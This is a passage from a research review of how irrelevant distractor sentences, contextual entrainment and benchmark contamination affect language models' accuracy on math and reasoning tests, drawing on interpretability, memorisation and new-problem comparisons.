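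The evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy is stronger for the Claude models, because their accuracy fell even when the tester set the token budget. It also fell in a third version of the test, which gave them a budget but said they needn't use it all. That version avoids a problem with ordering a model to use every token, which could push it to look for complications in a trivial question.

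In one of its errors, Claude Opus 4 used a distractor to calculate its answer. The question describes someone who has a board game and a video game. It adds a 13% chance that they came from abroad, a 61% chance about who gave them, and a friend's opinion that the total is probably no more than 38 and divisible by 2. After a few lines of working, the model answered 2. With the largest budget, it considered 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages, then multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26. The question isn't perfectly clear, since someone who owns those two games could own others, but no sensible reading gives 26. Changing 13% to 17% would show whether the answer changes to 34.

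Distractors about AI alignment, cognitive biases and the philosophy of perception never lowered accuracy by more than about 2 points. Gema and colleagues conclude that models can dismiss text from an unrelated field. However, Python code has little to do with fruit either, and they call the code "out-of-domain" in one place and "in-domain" in another. A better explanation may be that probabilities and code give a model something to work out, whereas a remark about how people perceive an apple doesn't.

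Longer reasoning didn't hurt Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini or o3 on GSM-IC either, even with the distractors closest to the problem. But the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning there, which may have been too few for any harm to appear. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) placed distracting instructions in reference text and found that turning on reasoning hurt Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters but helped some larger models.

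Distractors raised accuracy on one set of questions, which imitate famous puzzles but ask for something trivial. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of n share a birthday, and the model has to work out how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 often named the puzzle and tried to apply its usual solution. o3 did better when the prompt contained more distractors, presumably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise. OpenAI doesn't reveal o3's reasoning, so the only evidence for this explanation in o3's case is its scores.

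When a model's answer is a numerical estimate, a tester can check which facts the estimate depends on. Gema and colleagues had models predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. For a student whose real grade was 7.3, it predicted 7.2 without extended reasoning, 6.7 with a little and 5 with a lot, after focusing on the student's nine hours of daily exercise. Showing the model other students' habits and grades largely prevented the shift, which suggests that the problem was more a poor choice of evidence than an inability to use the right evidence.

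### Words that become likelier because they appear

A distractor can also influence a model without being used in any calculation. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a model is more likely to output tokens that appear in its prompt, even when they have nothing to do with the question, an effect they call contextual entrainment.

GPT-2 XL and four Llama models received an unfinished statement, such as "Greece is located on the continent of", after a short context: a related fact ("Japan is in Asia"), an unrelated fact, a false statement or one random word. In every condition, the token from the context became more likely, often by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. The models can't have been treating the random words as evidence, because a word like "Promotion" gives no information about Greece.

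A much likelier token can still be very unlikely. Models give each possible next token a score called a logit, and the gap between two logits sets the ratio of their probabilities:

p(right token) / p(distracting token) = e^(gap)

In Llama 3.1 8B's answers about capital cities, distracting context reduced the average logit gap between the right token and the distracting one from 10.76 to 7.69. The right token went from being about 47,000 times as likely as the distracting one to about 2,200 times as likely. The distracting token rose from an average rank of 1,757th to 38th, but the right token stayed first, so entrainment can be strong without causing errors.

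Related text sometimes helps. When Llama 3.1 8B had to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top suggestions included "love" and "football". When the prompt began with the fact that Russia's primary language is Russian, the model suggested Spanish. The added sentence didn't contain the answer, but it showed that the answer should be the name of a language. A tester who assumes every unneeded sentence does harm would miss such gains, which can cancel out losses in the average score.

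Niu and colleagues traced the effect to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For capital cities, they found 36 such heads among the model's 1,024. When they switched these heads off, the distracting token's average rank fell back to 1,290th, and the model lost little accuracy on other tasks. Other kinds of fact involved different sets of heads.

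Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, also measured accuracy. They put a true sentence about another city before questions such as which country Tokyo is in. Average accuracy across six models fell from 74.1% to 55.9%, but most of the loss came from models without instruction training.

| Model | Without training to follow instructions (%) | With that training (%) |
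|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.0 to 7.6 | 80.8 to 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 to 44.7 | 79.2 to 73.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4 to 54.4 | 80.8 to 81.4 |

The average drop was about 32 points without that training and 4 with it. Since people normally use the trained versions, 4 points is the more relevant figure.

Model size also matters, but its effect depends on the kind of distractor. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared older models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest, the boost that a false statement gave to its wrong answer shrank from 9.69 to 2.30 logits, while the boost to a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97.

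Entrainment explains some errors on the Mara item better than others. A misleading hint of 23 puts the wrong answer into the prompt, so entrainment can raise its probability directly. The sentence about pears raises the probability of 7, but the usual wrong answer is 25, which is not in the prompt. Entrainment could make the model more likely to write "7" in its working, but something else must make it add the 7 to the apples.

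### How Llama 3.3 70B settles on a wrong plan

Qu and Gomes looked for that further step inside Llama 3.3 70B, which lost 17 points on their rebuilt version of GSM-NoOp. The model passes its input through 80 layers, each of which updates an internal state for every token. Qu and Gomes divide this processing into four stages.

| Stage | Last layer | Equivalent for the Mara item |
|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | Two amounts gained and one lost; find what remains |
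| Operation planning | 36 | First + second − third |
| Operand binding | 40 | 14 + 9 − 5 |
| Computation | 80 | 18 |

Three of the boundaries were found by comparing internal states across problems and by training simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from those states. A probe could detect names and other story words with 78% accuracy before layer 22 but only 53%, about chance, from there on. The numbers needed for the calculation became readable at layer 40, and the final answer by layer 80. Planning was harder to probe because one plan can take many equivalent forms.

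For that stage they used activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts, copied the internal state at one layer from the first run into the second, and measured how far the answer changed. They first compared pairs of problems in which one needed an extra operation. Replacing the state of the whole question had its full effect before layer 22 but only 21% of that effect by layer 36, so by then the model had already taken the plan from the question. When two problems differed only in their numbers, the effect lasted longer, falling from 62% to 26% between layers 39 and 40.

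They then applied the method to distractors. The comparison text was their filler with the same numbers, padded where necessary with words such as "indeed" so that both versions had the same length. In 346 pairs, the model solved the version with filler and failed the one with the distractor. Qu and Gomes copied the question's state from the filler run into the distractor run and calculated

effect = (patched − distractor) / (filler − distractor)

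where each term is the log-probability of the right answer in that run. The effect was 1.00 up to layer 22 and 0.10 by layer 36.

The value of 1.00 in the early layers is unsurprising, since replacing the whole question that early effectively removes the distractor. The effect fades over the same layers as in problems that need different operations, and earlier than in problems with different numbers. This suggests that the distractor usually makes the model choose the wrong operations, rather than just use a wrong number in the right ones.

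### The adjustment that recovers half the failures

Qu and Gomes next looked for the attention heads involved. In each failed reply, they found the first sentence that used a number from the distractor. They then measured whether each head's attention to the distractor made the model more or less likely to start that sentence. In layers 23 to 36, they counted 163 heads that made it more likely and 134 that made it less likely. Doubling the output of a group of heads turned some failures into right answers.

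| Heads with doubled output | Share of failures recovered |
|---|---|
| The 134 that push against using the distractor | 0.51 |
| The 163 that push towards using it | 0.33 |
| Both groups | 0.45 |
| 135 random heads from other layers | 0.19 |

The 0.51 needs to be compared with the 0.19, because every item in this test began as a failure and almost any disturbance could correct some of them. The choice of heads accounts for the difference, about 0.32. A fair test of the adjustment as a repair would also count the right answers it makes wrong.

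Doubling the output of the heads that push towards the distractor also helped. This can happen because each head does many things besides reading the distractor, and doubling its output strengthens all of them. The roles also vary between models. In Gemma 2 9B, the group that pushes towards the distractor gave the largest gain over random heads, and in Qwen 2.5 14B the gains were smaller. Because the random heads came from other layers, the experiment is stronger evidence that a band of layers matters than that particular heads within it do.

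Switching heads off gave clearer evidence of what they do. Without the 297 heads in the two groups, Llama solved only 2% of the clean problems it had previously got right, compared with 98% when Qu and Gomes switched off the same number of random heads. Their annotators blamed 91% of the sampled failures on wrong or missing operations, against 10% for the random heads. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city 42 miles wide, so it needs 5,572 minutes to cover the whole city. The model had the right plan but answered 5,570 with random heads off, and answered 398 with the planning heads off. Because these failures came from switching heads off, the 91% doesn't measure what share of distractor failures are planning errors.

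### Reasoning and pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results on GSM-NoOp as evidence that models match patterns and do not reason. Qu and Gomes agree that the distractors hurt performance but reject the choice between pattern matching and reasoning. In their account, the model turns a story into an abstract problem, plans the operations, puts in the numbers and calculates, and distractors mainly disrupt the planning.

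A model that works through orderly stages may still match patterns within one of them. It could form an abstract plan but choose subtraction because the text says that some kiwis are smaller than average. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested nearly this, and their suggestion fits well with a failure of planning. It is therefore more useful to ask what makes the model choose an operation than whether it reasons. A tester can study this by changing the cue. If "five were smaller" leads to subtraction and "five were greener" doesn't, the model is responding to size and not just to an extra number.

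The recovered failures are also evidence against a simple capability limit. Doubling some outputs doesn't teach the model anything new, so for many of these items it already had what it needed to find the right plan. The failures that remained could still reflect a capability limit, or the adjustment may have been too crude to fix them.

These findings don't show whether the items were fair. A model that sensibly excludes small kiwis from the count would also use a different operation, and the change would appear in the same layers. Some of the "wrong" plans may therefore be reasonable.

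### Attention to irrelevant text

A model has to attend to a distractor both to use it and to reject it, so an attention map alone doesn't show which happened. Lee and colleagues found that a small Qwen model attended more to distractors when its answers were wrong. But the 134 heads in Qu and Gomes's study attend to the distractor and make the model less likely to use it.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that misspellings can draw a model's attention without clearly lowering its accuracy. Misspelt words break into unusual tokens, which draw extra attention. The team swapped neighbouring characters in GSM-IC problems, either in text needed for the solution or in the irrelevant sentence. Attention moved to the misspelt words in both cases, but accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the needed text was misspelt and by only 2.5 points, which could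 be chance, when the irrelevant sentence was. The irrelevant sentence was there throughout, so the 2.5 points measure the harm from misspelling it, not from adding it.

Zhu and colleagues separately analyzed 237 GSM8K answers from four models. After they allowed for other factors, damage to a number predicted which right answers turned wrong, but the amount of diverted attention did not. Answers turned wrong on 77% of the items with a damaged number and 33% of the others. Part of that gap may come from damage that changed the question. For example, swapping the digits of 14 gives 41, and a model that correctly solves the new problem will not give the original answer.

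Reducing attention to the unusual tokens lowered accuracy, by up to 31 points on GSM8K, because the misspelt words still carried information the model needed. A distractor, such as a sentence about pears, carries no such information, so reducing attention to it might work better. An attention map can suggest where to look, but only changing the text or the model's internal state can show what caused an error.

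### How far written reasoning and open models can be trusted

Written reasoning has a similar weakness. Models often follow a hint without mentioning it, so a reply that never refers to the pears may still depend on them. The reasoning can also justify an answer that the model reached another way. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) had a model write reasoning that would lead to a pupil's wrong answer. In one case the model worked out the right answer, 18, and then changed its calculation without justification to reach 36. The model knew the wrong answer in advance, so this doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use, but it does show that fluent reasoning can lead to a wrong answer without having produced that answer.

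A tester can check a model's explanation of its answer by changing the question to remove the stated cause. If the explanation for answering 25 is that pears are fruit too, asking "How many apples are left?" should change the answer back to 18. If the answer is still 25, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

Experiments on internal states require access to a model's weights, so most are limited to open models. Niu and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion parameters, and only on completing simple facts. Qu and Gomes used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, but it dates from 2024 and solved only 24% of their clean problems without written working. Much of their evidence for the four stages comes from those it solved. A current reasoning model can write out its plan and correct it if it wrongly includes the pears, so a wrong choice in the middle layers doesn't necessarily determine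 the answer. Researchers outside the companies can't patch the internal states of the strongest closed models, but they can still change 7 pears to 12 and check whether the answer changes from 25 to 30.

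## Testing the contamination explanation on models trained on the answers

Researchers can test the contamination explanation by training a model on a benchmark's answers and comparing it with a copy without that training. This is more direct than working out how a model reached 25, which doesn't show whether the Mara item was in its training data.

### What memorisation predicts

Suppose a model has memorised the Mara item and its answer, 18. Its response to an edited version depends on what triggers recall and on whether the edit changes the correct answer. The table compares two kinds of recall with the every-number rule.

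| Version | Right answer | Recall from a partial match | Recall from the exact wording only | Every-number rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean item | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Her brother's 7 pears added | 18 | 18 | No recall, so the model has to solve it | 25 |
| Mara gives away 6 apples, not 5 | 17 | 18 | No recall, so the model has to solve it | 17 |

Memorisation can hide the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence about pears, because the memorised answer is still correct. It can also cause a drop in score if the new sentence stops the model recalling that answer, but the model then gets the question wrong only if it can't do the sum or the pears mislead it. Changing the number of apples is a better test of recall, because it makes the memorised answer wrong.

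A drop in score when distractors are added is evidence of contamination only if contaminated models' scores drop more than those of uncontaminated models. Memorisation doesn't guarantee a larger drop, so a drop on its own is weak evidence.

The size of the drop also matters, because losing recall can remove only the points that recall added. If leaked answers raised a score from 80% to 84%, a distractor that prevented all recall but did no other harm would lower it by 4 points, so a drop of 20 points would need another cause.

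A model that has memorised the method as well as the answer can still solve a question after a number is changed. *MATH-Perturb* separates simple edits, which keep the method, from hard edits, which make the original steps inapplicable. For example, if Mara gives 5 apples to each of two friends, the memorised steps still lead to 18, but the right answer is 13. This version also needs an extra step, so a model might get it wrong just because it is harder.

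### Edits that keep the answer

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of editing items to stop memorised answers from raising scores. They began with 14 open models, excluded four that showed signs of contamination, and trained the other ten on the answers to five benchmarks. These ten models have 3 to 34 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

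For mild contamination, the team mixed three copies of a benchmark with 20,000 other examples and trained models on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, they trained models on the benchmark alone three times. The models saw every benchmark item three times in both cases, so the main difference was the 20,000 other examples.

They judged each edit by two measures:

- **Fidelity:** the share of items on which the uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the edit.
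- **Resistance:** the share of edited items on which the contaminated and uncontaminated copies get the same result.

A good edit needs both resistance and fidelity. An edit that made every item unsolvable would have perfect resistance, because both copies of the model would fail every item, but it would have poor fidelity.

The next table shows the percentage of items on which the two copies got different results after intensive contamination. Each figure is 100% minus resistance, averaged over the ten models. RepliQA is a set of questions about invented people and places.

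| Edit | RepliQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 26.3 |
| A meaningless web address before the question | 40.2 | 26.2 |
| Some words replaced with synonyms | 31.2 | 25.8 |
| An on-topic introduction before the question | 26.1 | 26.2 |
| Translation into Chinese | 4.1 | 25.0 |

RepliQA is the clearer test of memory because a model can hardly guess facts about invented people. One model gained 92.9 points from intensive contamination, so it had scored at most 7.1% before. Nearly all the differences between the copies must therefore be answers that the contaminated copy had memorised. Adding the web address left those memories intact, adding the introduction removed about a third of the contaminated copy's advantage, and translation removed almost all of it.

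On GSM8K, even translation barely reduced the differences, so much of the contaminated models' advantage there may not come from remembering the wording. Training on worked solutions could also have improved their arithmetic or taught them to give answers in the form the scoring program requires. The differences also include some items that the contaminated copies got wrong but had previously solved.

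Sun and colleagues found that none of the 16 edits meant to preserve the answer had significantly higher resistance on every benchmark than leaving the questions unchanged. The strongest edits combined several changes, but they also altered the uncontaminated models' results. One combination had a fidelity of only 68.6% on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. It also sometimes changed the right answer, for example by adding "In the United States" to a question about the voting age.

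Writing new questions on the same topics raised resistance on MMLU from 85.2% to as much as 96.5%, but with a fidelity of about 66%. Low fidelity means the new questions no longer measure the same thing as the originals, though they may still be good questions.

The meaningless web address also changed 11.5% of the uncontaminated models' results on GSM8K. A tester therefore can't conclude that a model had memorised an item because it fails that item after a harmless edit. None of the 20 edits added a number that a model could mistakenly use, so the study doesn't show how contaminated models respond to the pears.

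### Edits that change the answer

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. They kept each question and its options but changed the picture so that a different option became correct. In one example, the question asks for the speed limit, and the sign changes from 35 to 45 while the rest of the road layout stays the same. GPT-4o described the new scene, an image generator drew it, and people removed any picture that left the answer unclear. Of the 765 items in RealWorldQA, one of the two benchmarks, 440 remained.

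The team also made the questions easier without changing the correct answers, by replacing the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions. The table shows percentage accuracy on the other benchmark, MMStar. The contaminated copies had trained on the test items three times.

| Model | Original | Same answer, easier options | New picture, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, uncontaminated | 37.8 | 71.9 | 69.3 |
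| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, contaminated | 54.3 | 69.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, uncontaminated | 62.0 | 94.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, contaminated | 96.0 | 93.1 | 63.6 |

The contaminated copies scored almost as well as the uncontaminated ones when the answer stayed the same, and far worse when it changed. This would be expected if the models recalled answers from a partial match. The contaminated LLaVA scored 15 points higher when the options were made easier, so a tester who made only that edit and looked for a lower score would have missed the contamination.

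*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, the 2024 study that introduced the edit that makes options easier, reports a different result. Its contaminated models gained much less than uncontaminated ones or got worse. Park and colleagues point out that the study's models had been trained on a single benchmark 36 times, far more exposure than usual.

The uncontaminated models did much better on the redrawn pictures, partly because these often show the important detail more clearly. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two copies of LLaVA on the redrawn pictures, where the contaminated copy scored 31 points lower.

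The largest fall, about 46 points, was on pairs of real photographs. A model trained on one photograph from each pair scored 98.6% on those and 53.1% on the others, while the uncontaminated model scored about 66% on both. About 33 points of the fall come from the inflated starting score. The remaining 13 or so come from questions that the model would probably have got right if it hadn't trained on the answers.

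An edit can also change too much. One redrawn scene with a school bus and a black car changed so many details that a contaminated model answered correctly, presumably because the picture no longer triggered the memorized answer. An edit meant to expose recall should change the answer and little else, for example by changing the number of apples given away from 5 to 6.

*Hubble* (2025) found a similar result when leaked items were included in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Its models did better on those items but not on minimal pairs, which are nearly identical sentences with different answers.

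### Edits that change the difficulty

Rewording a problem can make it easier or harder even if the answer stays the same. In *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) tested this by writing addition problems for 1,000 pairs of numbers, each pair with 5 to 14 digits in total, in seven different wordings. Before any further training, Llama 2 7B did best with "Find the sum of" and worst with "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values".

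They then trained the model on 700 of the pairs, each in one wording, and tested it on all 1,000 in every wording. The model often did better on pairs it had seen. But for sums with 5, 6, 7 or 11 digits, it did better on unseen pairs in some wordings than on seen pairs in others. Wording could therefore affect scores more than contamination did.

Rewording can mislead a tester if it changes how hard the questions are. Harder wording lowers an uncontaminated model's score, which makes the model look contaminated. A contaminated model's score can stay level if the new wording is easier, because the easier wording makes up for the loss of recall.

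Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured the first problem on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a short text. Uncontaminated Llama 2 models scored about 21 points lower on reworded items, a drop as large as the one in models another team had deliberately contaminated. Rewording had made the misleading endings harder to reject.

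Subtracting the uncontaminated model's drop from the contaminated model's fixes this. Across four benchmarks, the corrected drop averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the original test items, and was −1.2 points for two control models trained on the official training questions instead. The same correction would also work for a distractor test, but it requires an uncontaminated version of the same model, which outsiders rarely have.

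The corrected measure did not detect models trained on the reworded items. Relative to the uncontaminated model, they scored 9.1 points better on the reworded items than on the originals, because they had memorised the rewording. Comparing the reworded items with newly written ones detected these models, with a difference of 33.4 points.

### How many copies it takes

Most of these experiments contaminated models that had already been trained. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems and their solutions. Scores stayed near zero with up to 10 copies and rose sharply at around 100.

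Accuracy fell back to between 0% and 0.04% when the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and to zero when they kept the wording but changed the numbers. Both kinds of edit were equally damaging because these models had memorised the exact text and had almost no mathematical ability.

Larger models seem to depend less on exact wording. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, trained Llama 2 7B on reworded versions of GSM8K problems and tested it on the originals. Its solve rate on each problem changed almost as much as when it trained on the originals. The two studies also used different methods and timing to introduce the leaked items, so model size may not be the only reason their results differ.

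The length of the answer also matters, because a model reciting a solution has to choose the right token at every step. If it has a 99% chance each time, it gets through 100 tokens about 37% of the time but 400 tokens less than 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this chance usually rises as the recitation goes on. With enough copies in the training data, it rises so quickly that a model can reliably recite even a long solution.

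More random word choice disrupts long recitations. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, but only by about 2 in those trained on 10 copies or fewer. A distractor could do similar damage by making each remembered token slightly less likely, but the team did not test that. This effect would be smaller for a multiple-choice item, where the model needs to recall only one letter.

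### Remembering an item and getting it right

A model can memorise a question without answering it correctly. In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave three older 7-billion-parameter models the MMLU questions and counted an item as memorised if the model could reproduce the answer options word for word. Between 909 and 982 of the 14,006 items were memorised by this measure, depending on the model. Accuracy on these items was 47.2% lower on average than on the rest.

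The study concludes that rote learning is associated with weaker understanding. But it compares different questions, and nobody controlled which ones the models had seen. Most of the memorised items were absent from a harder selection of MMLU questions, which Xu, Hu and colleagues take as a sign that the memorised items are fairly easy. These items could still be unusual in other ways. For example, a model may be able to guess a predictable list of options without having seen it. The team removed items with repeated options for this reason, but that doesn't catch every predictable list. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites an argument that memorisation can't be distinguished from predictability at all in short sequences.

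The finding does show that a model's ability to recite a question is poor evidence that recall raised its score. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work that distinguishes storing a test item from using it to answer, and notes that a model can store an item without using it. The results for the small models in the dose study are consistent with this. Training on even one copy of the MATH test set made its text much more predictable to almost all of them, but their scores barely changed until they had seen many more copies.

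### Averages that hide opposite errors

A contaminated model can do better than an uncontaminated one on some questions and worse on others, and these differences can cancel out in the overall score. The same can happen between runs on clean and altered questions.

Hou and colleagues found such cancellation when they compared methods for suppressing memorised answers. They trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on 660 GSM8K test problems, left the other 659 out, and collected 50 replies to each problem. If p is the share of replies that are correct, two ways to measure the difference from the uncontaminated model are

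average gap = | mean of (p contaminated − p uncontaminated) |

per-question gap = mean of | p contaminated − p uncontaminated |

Positive and negative differences cancel out in the average gap but add up in the per-question gap. One suppression method had a per-question gap of 0.19, even though its average gap of only 0.02 suggested a nearly perfect repair. The method had left some problems inflated, which added 0.10 to the per-question gap, and pushed others below their proper level, which added 0.08.

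The study's main figure for this method is higher still, at 0.29, because the study groups problems by how often the uncontaminated model solves them and gives every group equal weight. By that measure, the method barely improved on doing nothing, which scored 0.33. But it halved the simple per-question gap, from 0.38 to 0.19.

Chance also keeps a per-question gap above zero. Two batches of 50 replies per question from the same uncontaminated model had a gap of 0.04. With one reply per question, the gap was 0.19, as large as the one left by the suppression method.

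The same cancellation could happen in a distractor test. Recall might protect a contaminated model on the items it has memorised, while training on those items makes it more easily misled on the rest. Its average score could then fall by as much as its uncontaminated copy's. Reporting the drops for leaked and unleaked items separately would reveal the difference.

### Fine-tuning and accidental exposure

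Benchmark data usually makes up a much larger share of the training data when contamination is deliberate than when it is accidental. In the mild version of the experiment by Sun and colleagues, GSM8K made up about one training example in six. By comparison, ten copies of the MATH test set contain about 14 million tokens, which would be about one part in 700,000 of a training set of 10 trillion tokens.

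The effect of contamination also depends on when the model sees the answers. Fine-tuning puts them at the end of training, so no later training weakens the memory. In the dose study, adding fresh text weakened the effect of contamination. Further training on the official MATH training problems made the test solutions less predictable to models that had seen many copies of them, apparently because the models forgot some of what they had memorised. *How Much Is Left Matters* cites evidence that later training can also make the effects of contamination reappear, and that a short stage of training with rewards can hide contamination from detectors.

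Accidental exposure also takes more forms than deliberate training does. *Excess Separability* lists exact copies, paraphrases, source documents without the questions, and discussions of the benchmark, all of which raise scores by different amounts. Most of the deliberate experiments trained models on the questions with their answers, in much the same format as the test.

To imitate accidental contamination more closely, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 other training examples and trained a model on them once. The leak didn't raise the model's score on the original pictures, which was 51.8%, compared with 52.1% for the uncontaminated model. On the redrawn pictures, the contaminated model scored 50.0% and the uncontaminated one 56.4%. The team counts any fall as contamination, so it flagged the contaminated model for a fall of 1.8 points, or eight questions out of 440. A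 fall that small could be chance, although the gap between the two models on the redrawn pictures suggests that the leak had some effect.

Model size complicates the comparison further. The larger models in the dose study gained more from the same number of copies, but they lost that advantage sooner when they trained on extra fresh text. The largest had only 344 million parameters and almost no mathematical ability. A current model could remember the Mara item and also be able to solve it, and none of these experiments shows what such a model would do when the pears are added.

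## Repeating the test on problems no model has seen

Outsiders rarely have an uncontaminated copy of a model to compare it with, but they can compare its results on a published benchmark with its results on new problems of matched difficulty. Running each set with and without the insertion gives four scores per model instead of two. The table shows percentage accuracy for two invented models.

| | Clean | With distractor | Drop (points) |
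|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, published items | 90 | 78 | 12 |
| Model A, new items | 80 | 69 | 11 |
| Model B, published items | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Model B, new items | 72 | 70 | 2 |

The new items suggest that Model A is more easily distracted than Model B, although the published items alone suggest the reverse. Model A's score drops almost as much on problems it can't have seen as on the published ones, so memory of the published items doesn't explain the drop. The only sign that Model A may be contaminated is the 10-point gap between its clean scores on the published and new items.

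The distractor lowers Model B's score on the new items by only 2 points, and with it the model scores 70% on both sets. The distractor mainly removed the 18-point advantage the model had on the published items. That would happen if the model recalled answers from the exact wording and the extra sentence blocked the recall.

Comparing two drops takes more data than measuring one. With 200 items in each set and results changing on 16% of them, the difference between the drops is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Model A's difference of 1 point is therefore consistent with a moderate effect of contamination, while Model B's difference of 18 points is far too large to be due to chance.

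### When the two sets are not equally hard

Suppose the new problems are harder, and a model that had seen neither set would score 10 points lower on them. Model A may then have no contamination. We can't tell from its four scores whether the new problems are harder or its memory of the old ones survives the distractor, because either would leave a similar gap between the old and new problems in both the clean and altered scores.

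Model B's pattern can also arise without contamination. The published set might contain many problems that the model can only just solve, while the new set contains problems that are either easy or too hard for it. Scores fall mainly on the borderline problems, so testers need to match the spread of difficulty as well as the average.

Even heavy contamination barely shows when scores are near the ceiling. If a model would get 98% of the published items right without having seen them, recall can add at most 2 points. A high clean score may also make the drop smaller. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that models' answers became more stable across different prompts as benchmarks approached saturation.

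Model A's score drops by almost the same number of points on the published and new items, but its errors increase by a factor of 2.2 on the published items and 1.6 on the new ones. Model B shows a clear difference between the two sets by either measure, since its errors triple on the published items and hardly change on the new ones.

In comparisons of old and new problems, it is hard to rule out a difference in difficulty. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a reasoning model with a training cutoff of July 2024 solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of the 30 from 2025. The paper suggests that the new problems were harder, because the model finished its reasoning on a smaller share of them and was right whenever it finished. But a model may also finish sooner when it remembers the answer, so recall could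 explain part of the gap.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that three models did better on competition problems from before their training cutoffs than on later ones. The advantage was consistent for the International Mathematical Olympiad but mixed or reversed for some other contests, which suggests that differences in difficulty also affected the results.

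### Matching the difficulty

Asking people to rate the problems is not enough, because a problem can be harder for a particular model without looking harder to a person. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, write the gap between a model's scores on published and new versions of a problem as

observed gap = effect of exposure + difference in difficulty

They estimate the last term from a set of problems that have never been public, each with a first version and later rewrites. This set may not behave exactly like the benchmark, so they also show how the conclusion changes as the assumed difference between the two grows.

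Another check is to run a model older than both sets, since any gap in its clean scores must come from difficulty or chance. But Xiao and Cheng found that most of the benchmarks they examined had no such model. Models that old also tend to be weaker, so a problem that is hard for them may be easy for a current model.

The best solution is to write all the problems together and choose at random which half to publish. *GIM* (2026) compared the public and private parts of one benchmark across 47 model configurations. Ability estimates from the two parts correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as doing better on the public part. Such a comparison can miss an advantage that all the models share, because the public problems could look easier without any one model looking contaminated.

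Rewording published problems doesn't make them new. Opoku and Banahene trained four models on the wording of 100 problems. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing scores on the originals and the paraphrases would therefore have revealed only about 6 of the 25 points.

Not every model has seen every published problem, either. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. It gave each model some solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test problems word for word with their answers, although they weren't in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%. A low figure doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the problems, but the results of a four-cell test with GSM8K as the published set could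 mean different things for these two models.

### A red herring in graduate economics

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, ran a large test on unpublished problems. The benchmark, GERB, has 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems on topics such as monopoly, labour supply and signalling, each with one verified answer. Each problem appears with and without a red herring (a distractor that looks relevant), and with and without a request for a complete explanation, which makes four versions.

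Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, producing 45,402 usable answers. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which now have successors. The typical problem was 226 words long, and the typical red herring was 37 words. The table shows average accuracy.

| | Clean (%) | Red herring (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation requested | 55.2 | 43.6 | 11.6 |
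| Explanation requested | 62.2 | 49.1 | 13.1 |

Overall, the red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.6. The interval is wide despite the large number of answers because they come from only 60 problems. The drop is about a fifth of the clean score of 58.7%. Akimitsu describes it as about a quarter of the models' accuracy, but gets that figure by dividing the drop by the average of the clean and altered scores. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy but did not reduce the drop.

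Thirty-seven of the 38 models scored lower with the red herring. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, which is well within chance. The worst-affected model lost 27.3 points. Stronger models lost about as many points as weaker ones, and reasoning models were not clearly less affected than the others.

| Type of model | Number | Clean (%) | Red herring (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
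|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5 | 55.1 | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 23% |
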